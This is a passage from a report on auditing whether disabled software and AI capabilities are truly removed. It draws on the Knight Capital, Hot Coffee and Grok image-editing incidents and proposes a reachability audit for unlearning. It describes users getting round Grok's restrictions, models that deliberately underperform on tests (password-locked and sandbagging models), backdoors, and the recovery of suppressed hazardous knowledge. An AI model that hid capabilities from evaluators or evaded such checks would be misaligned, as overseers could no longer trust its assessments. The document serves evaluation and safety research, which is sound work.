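In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. A call graph of the new code could not have shown the problem, because the path to Power Peg was on the server that still ran the old code.

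On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which was far more dangerous than when Knight retired it, because it had since lost its counter and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages, and anyone who took the wording literally would have wrongly concluded that Power Peg was off. To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and orders then activated Power Peg on those too. Returning to an earlier version can restore a capability. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented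 the losses. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

### The disabled scenes in Grand Theft Auto

In 2005, players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* found an unfinished sexual mini-game that the game's makers, Take-Two and Rockstar, had made unreachable in normal play before release. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), the mini-game's code was still on every disc, together with unused images of nude characters.

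The PC version went on sale in June 2005. Two days later, an outside programmer published Hot Coffee, a small program that enabled the mini-game. Within weeks, console players could also reach it by modifying their machines or adding an accessory, installing special software and entering codes. The PlayStation 2 disc had contained the same material since October 2004, so the fact that nobody had publicly reported it for about eight months was no evidence that it was gone.

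The industry's rating board had given the game a "Mature" rating without knowing about the mini-game. At the time, its published rules required companies to disclose content that players could unlock with cheat codes, but did not cover content reachable only by modifying the code. The companies had described what a player could see without modifying the code. The FTC nevertheless charged them with deceiving customers, because the disabled material was relevant to the rating. In July 2005 the board withdrew the rating, and the companies agreed not to contest a change to "Adults Only".

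According to the FTC's settlement announcement, the companies offered a patch that disabled the Hot Coffee program and later published a second edition without the images or the mini-game. The patch worked only for players who installed it, and the material stayed on their discs. Only the second edition removed it from the product. Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

### Grok's image editing

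In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, including images of children. Grok had an account on the social network X, and users could make it edit a picture by replying to a post. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026). But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription. According to TechSpot, the restriction stopped free users only when they made a request in a public reply, and they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in its phone app.

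On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, this time for subscribers as well. The next day, the Washington Times (2026) noted several reports suggesting that the editing still worked. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*, published after the change, reported that the separate Grok app and website still seemed able to produce such images.

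These announcements restricted who could use the feature and where, so they were not claims to have removed it from the model. Someone who tested only public replies to Grok might still have concluded that free users had lost access. UK law left a similar gap. Ofcom's investigation covered X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits what the regulator can do about images made with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The investigation therefore largely excluded the separate app. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argued in December that the European Commission's investigation is still a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

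### How often disabled capabilities return

The incidents show that people reach disabled capabilities outside the laboratory, and that they may not need to rebuild anything to do so. Knight's customers sent ordinary orders, PC players installed a small program, and Grok's users opened a different app.

We can't estimate from these three incidents how often removals fail, because we don't know how many removals companies attempt or how many of those fail. One incident became public because a company lost a fortune, another because a programmer went looking for hidden content, and the third because a large number of people saw the images. Nobody reports on a disabled function that stays unused, and a company that finds and fixes such a problem privately has little reason to announce it.

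Knight and Take-Two also ran conventional software, in which investigators could identify the remaining code. Their cases are good evidence about servers, old versions and shipped files, which AI products have too, but not about how often unlearning fails inside a model. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of removals before knowing their outcomes and then test them all, as Brown and colleagues did with debloating tools.

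## What an adequate reachability audit would contain

People had already reached Power Peg and the disabled scenes in *Grand Theft Auto* by the time regulators worked out how they could be reached. A reachability audit would look for such routes before a company announces a removal, but there is no accepted standard for one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, lists standardised evaluation among the field's unsolved problems. It concludes that the leading benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

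Any procedure is therefore only a proposal for now. The one below takes several parts from published work: the comparison with a reference model, tests of derived capabilities, a limit on the information a test may supply, and the use of models with deliberately hidden capabilities to check the auditor. The exact form of the claim, the map of resources needed to recover the capability, and the table of minimum tests were put together for this report and are not based on any standard.

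### The claim to be tested

"We removed virology" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the capability, a success rate s, a declared set P of access paths, a budget B and the version of the system. It then states that no path in P costing B or less reaches the success rate s. If C(s) is the cost of the cheapest path in P that does reach it, the claim is

C(s) > B.

For example, a company might claim that nobody with a customer account and $10,000 to spend can get its assistant to complete 5% of a set of virology tasks. Lin and colleagues' definition for agents also takes the worst case within a declared boundary, but it doesn't specify a budget.

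The claim could be true even if the company has only suppressed the capability, as long as nobody outside the company can reach the weights. To support a claim of removal, the auditor therefore also needs access to the weights and has to show that C(s) is about as large as N(s), the cost of teaching the capability to a comparable never-exposed model.

### A map of states and costs

An auditor can draw the system as a graph. Each node is a state, defined by the model version and its weights, the contents of its memory, the tools it can use and the backups that still exist. Each arrow is a step that someone could take, labelled with the effort it requires. Adding up the effort of the steps gives the total for a path, and a computer can find the path with the lowest total the way a navigation program finds the shortest route.

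Suppose the company with the virology model has released its weights, and an auditor finds four ways to get the model to complete half of the virology tasks. The costs in this example are invented.

| Path | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open a customer account and search the company's index, which still holds the virology papers | $20 |
| Download the weights and fine-tune them on public biology articles | $300 |
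| Buy a stolen administrator password and load the original model from a backup | $5,000 |
| Download the weights, assemble a virology dataset and fine-tune on it | $22,000 |

C(s) is at most $20. Deleting the papers from the index raises it to $300, and a better unlearning method might raise it to $5,000. If the company also destroys the backup, only the last path is left. A model that was never exposed would need the same dataset and training, so the capability is then gone as far as the auditor can tell.

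The audit's figure for the effort needed to reach the capability is always an upper bound, because someone may find an easier path that the auditor missed. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every path, and such arguments are available for only some parts of the system.

### Stating the capability

The auditor first has to decide which tasks count as part of the capability. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget bomb-making leaves open whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or much of the relevant chemistry too. Analyzing the training data can't settle this, so the developer has to choose a boundary and publish it.

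The list should include *derived capabilities*, which Yoon and colleagues define as competence that a model plausibly gained from the forget set and can apply beyond that set's examples. They propose testing these with tasks that reuse none of the forget set's prompts. For instance, a model that has unlearned worked mathematics problems should be tested on new kinds of problem. A *derived-capability probe* for virology might require the model to find the mistake in an unfamiliar experiment.

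The proposal assumes that the developer can specify the forget set exactly and has a reference model trained without it. When full retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model, a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, or a rerun of only the training stage that used the forget set. The developer has to state what the substitute does not represent.

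Scoring the probes by how closely the unlearned model matches the reference suits a claim about data. An auditor concerned with dangerous capabilities should compare the unlearned model's score with the reference's to judge removal, and also look at the unlearned model's score on its own to judge danger.

The audit also needs to vary the format of its questions. Feng and colleagues recommend a table of leakage across formats, and one of their experiments supports this. They searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer. When the model had to choose a letter, the search succeeded less often after unlearning with NPO than on the original model. When the model had to write the answer out, the search tended to succeed more often after unlearning.

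### Listing the paths and searching them

The paths that belong in P depend on who might try them. Shankar and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send queries, those who also know facts such as the model's family or the unlearning method, and those with full access to the model. Most published evaluations assume the first kind. According to the survey, suppression is enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge and backdoors require true forgetting, which none of the methods it reviews reliably achieves.

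*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) similarly ranks behavioural checks through queries as the weakest level of assurance.

The auditor should exhaustively analyse the discrete parts of the system, such as the code around the model, the permissions, the list of tools, the servers and the backups. This analysis should use call graphs and permission rules, and assume that a step is possible unless it can be ruled out. If the auditor then finds no path to the capability, that result covers every path within the analysed parts.

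Nobody can enumerate what a trained network will do, so the auditor has to search the learned parts for the capability with the strongest attacks available. These include adaptive prompting, repeated sampling, editing activations, rounding the weights, and fine-tuning on facts independent of the test questions. A failed search is evidence of removal only to the extent that the search would have found the capability if it were there, so the auditor also has to measure how likely the search was to find it.

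### Three controls

The auditor should run the whole procedure on three other models. The original model shows whether the tests can detect the capability when nothing hides it. The never-exposed model shows how much of the capability the tests themselves supply and how much a model can guess. A model known to contain a deliberately hidden capability shows whether the auditor can find it.

The closest published precedent is *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, by Yang and Yeung (2026). They taught invented facts to nine small language models, with five random seeds each, and trained matching reference models on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They then ran their own tests on the original models, the reference models and several models in which they had deliberately suppressed those facts.

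Yang and Yeung's first certificate failed this check. It used fixed pass marks for forgetting, keeping other facts, and returning to the original state after relearning. The reference models, which had never seen the forgotten facts, passed all three in 1 of the 45 cases. The original models failed the mark for keeping other facts in 41 cases, although they had lost nothing. Without these controls, Yang and Yeung might have blamed the unlearning methods for a fault in the pass marks.

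One component worked much better. It measures how well a model predicts reworded versions of the forgotten facts and similar facts that no model ever learned, subtracts the base model's score on each, and compares the two results. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

Even so, a model with all the knowledge still in its weights passed every test that relied on outputs alone in 12 of the 45 cases. Yang and Yeung made this model just by subtracting 10 from the original model's scores for the words of the answers it was meant to forget. They note that catching it takes relearning or access to the model's internals.

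The work also shows how a test can be unable to fail anyone. Their test ranks m forgotten facts against n never-learned ones, and its smallest possible p-value is

1 / C(m + n, m),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four facts of each kind, that is 1/70, or about 0.014. Because they were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, they needed a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 before rejecting any of them. The test therefore passed all 820 unlearned models, and would have done so however much they remembered. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820.

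One never-exposed reference model may not be enough either. When Yang and Yeung retrained theirs, its scores on individual facts shifted by up to about 0.93 nats (a factor of about 2.5 in probability) in nine cases out of ten. An auditor with a single reference could mistake a chance difference of that size for leftover knowledge.

Never-learned facts can't always substitute for a never-exposed model. On TOFU, the test rejected every unlearned model because even the retrained reference could predict the forgotten answers from the style of the other answers. Yang and Yeung treat "uncertified" as the right verdict in this case. Their revised certificate certified at least one model in 15 of the 45 cases and none in the other 30. Requiring a yes-or-no verdict would have hidden that uncertainty.

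### Calibrating the auditor with password-locked models

For the third control, the auditor needs a model whose hidden capability someone can verify. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes such models, which are fine-tuned to answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The experimenter uses the password to confirm that the capability is there, and the auditor has to find it without the password.

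Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered the hidden performance. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Without demonstrations, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers. This method worked only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly, and it did poorly on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate a small model that was very bad at mathematics.

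Capabilities locked by fine-tuning may be easier to recover than those hidden naturally. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the hidden skill may be unusually prominent in their models because they had specifically trained it. An audit of unlearning should therefore add a control that more closely resembles unlearning, such as Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays hidden in its early layers.

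*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial in which the auditors did badly. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, prompting and probing activations. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming on purpose.

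The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement did not reliably show that a capability had been hidden. The auditors made two correct classifications out of five.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the arithmetic behind this problem. Let q₁ be the probability that a search succeeds on a model that has the capability, and q₀ the probability that it appears to succeed on one that lacks it. A failed search multiplies the odds that the capability is present by

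(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance that the capability survives at 50%. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a failed search lowers that chance to 10%. If q₀ is instead 85%, a failed search lowers it only to 40%, even though the search finds hidden capabilities just as often. Reporting only q₁, the success rate on locked models, would hide this difference.

Estimating these rates takes many models. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 90% would have to find the hidden capability in 29 out of 29 locked models. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across all their games, and say this is too few for any statistical guarantee.

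### What 300 failures can and can't establish

Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection, and the capability appears in none of the answers. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% per trial.

The calculation requires independent trials. Ten answers to each of 30 questions don't count as 300 independent trials, because a question that fails once will probably fail again. The bound also weakens when the auditor tests several paths. With 300 trials on each of 20 paths, the bound for each path has to rise to about 2% for all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence.

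A rate of 1% may still be far too high if an attacker can try many times. The number of tests needed rises quickly as the limit is lowered, and Kaur calculates that even 520 clean results hardly distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

The more serious problem is that attackers don't draw prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always brings out the capability and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, and 300 random draws will miss the working prompt 97% of the time. An attacker who keeps modifying the prompts that came closest to working might find it in a few hundred steps, then succeed every time and share the prompt with others. The auditor's bound is still correct for the average over random prompts, but it doesn't limit this attacker's success rate.

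Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address part of this problem. They estimate how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This lets them forecast rare failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they tested. The forecast helps a developer who expects a billion ordinary requests, but someone who designs prompts to elicit the behaviour may succeed more often than it predicts.

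An adaptive attack counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. If an attack program tries 300 prompts, each based on the last, and none succeeds, that is one failure, not 300. One failure can still be valuable evidence if the search is good. By Kaur's calculation, a single failed search with q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10% provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% rate.

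### Reporting a cost and repeating the audit

The audit should report the highest success rate reached at several levels of effort, alongside the same figures for the never-exposed model, because a verdict of "pass" doesn't show how hard the auditor tried. If no attack worked, the auditor can name the methods tried and report that recovering the capability with them takes more effort than the audit allowed.

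Hu and colleagues propose a simpler pair of numbers for private information: α is the model's error on the forgotten material before the audit, and β is its error after the auditor's best attack. If the error falls from 0.9 to 0.3, they treat the drop of 0.6 as a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability, because another auditor might recover more. Reporting the resources the attack required would also show who could carry it out.

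The result applies to only one version of one system. Compressing the weights, fine-tuning the model for a customer, adding a tool or returning to an older release changes the graph, so the auditor has to repeat at least the affected tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until certification and acts afterwards.

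### Evidence that the provider produces

Some 2026 proposals audit the act of unlearning instead of searching for the capability. In Tiwary and colleagues' scheme, the provider compares the original and unlearned models on each answer. For an answer of n word pieces, the gap is

G = (1/n) × Σ [log p₀(word piece) − log pᵤ(word piece)],

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives each piece and pᵤ is the probability from the unlearned one. *Auditability* is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the forget set has a larger gap than one from the retain set. A score of 0.5 means that the gap doesn't distinguish the two sets at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

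When a method scores below 0.95, extra training pushes the average gap on the forget set towards 6, at which point each word piece is about 400 times less likely on average. When the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors, the full procedure raised gradient ascent's score from 0.623 to 1.000.

A high score is good evidence that the model changed on the requested data, but weak evidence that any knowledge was removed. RMU scored 0.999 on the same test without any extra training, yet other researchers have recovered most of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove.

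The scheme also assumes that the provider computes the score honestly, keeps the weights secret and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights could, in theory, exploit the gap to extract the data a user had asked to delete. The scheme could serve as a receipt for a deletion request if the user trusts the company, but it is unsuitable for a model with public weights.

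*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* has the auditor repeatedly train a model and run the unlearning procedure, choosing at random which of several batches of data go into the forget set. The auditor then tries to guess from the unlearned model which batches were chosen. Guesses that beat chance establish a lower bound on how much information the procedure leaks. This checks the procedure itself rather than a provider's account of it, but few auditors could afford to train a large language model many times.

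### Minimum tests for the four operations

The table applies the procedure to the four kinds of removal. Each claim in the last column assumes that the tests succeeded, the controls behaved as they should, and the auditor reports the budget.

| Operation | Minimum tests | Access needed | Strongest claim warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting code | Call-graph analysis from every entry point, with uncertain calls included; a search for duplicates, plug-ins, old servers and backups; the same inputs run on the old and new programs | Source code, the finished program and a list of everything installed | No call path in the analysed system leads to the deleted code, and the tests found no other code that does the same job |
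| Unlearning | Written answers and derived-capability probes; repeated sampling and adaptive prompts; fine-tuning on independent facts; rounding the weights; the complete product with its tools | The original and changed weights, never-exposed models or a stated substitute, and the product's tools and memory | Within the budget, the attacks recovered no more than they did from never-exposed models |
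| Ablation of refusal | Complete replies judged for compliance and correctness, with several kinds of refusal and system prompt; retraining the model to refuse | The weights, and a comparable model that never learned to refuse | The model rarely refuses the tested requests, and teaching it to refuse again costs about as much as teaching the comparison model |
| Backdoor removal | The known trigger and its variants in many kinds of request; retuning on a few triggered examples; a search for other triggers, calibrated on planted ones | The weights, the trigger and a clean comparison model | The known backdoor is about as hard to restore as it is to plant in a clean model; for unknown triggers, only that a search with a stated detection rate found none |

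Only the first row contains a claim about every path, and that claim holds only if the call graph is complete. The claims in the other three rows depend on searches, so a better attack could disprove them. A developer who can't give an auditor the weights should limit the claim to what customers can reach.

### Who sets the budget

A developer who knows of a $12,000 attack could choose a budget of $10,000 and pass. To prevent this, the auditor should fix the budget, the paths and the success rate before testing begins, and publish the results at several levels of spending. Readers can then look at the figure for the kind of attacker they worry about, such as a well-funded laboratory or a casual customer.

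Money alone is also a poor measure of some attacks. A prompt that contains the answer costs almost nothing, so the audit should include the injection budget that Feng and colleagues proposed. It should also list data and expert time separately, because an attacker may have plenty of one and little of the other.

The auditor's own budget also matters. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who must decide whether a model never saw certain data or saw it and then unlearned it. The auditor pays a fixed price for each inspection, so a regulator with little money will miss some violations. The choice of budget is still subjective, and cheaper computing or a new attack can make last year's choice obsolete. But a test with no stated budget is still limited by whatever the testers happened to spend.

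### Capabilities that anyone can teach again

Another objection is that removal means little when anyone with enough data can teach a model the capability again. The audit therefore reports N(s) as well as C(s). If the two are about equal, the company can fairly say that it removed the capability, and N(s) shows how much protection the removal gives.

The objection is stronger when N(s) is small, as it was for the filtered protein models. The developer would then have to rely on restricting access to the weights or the training data.
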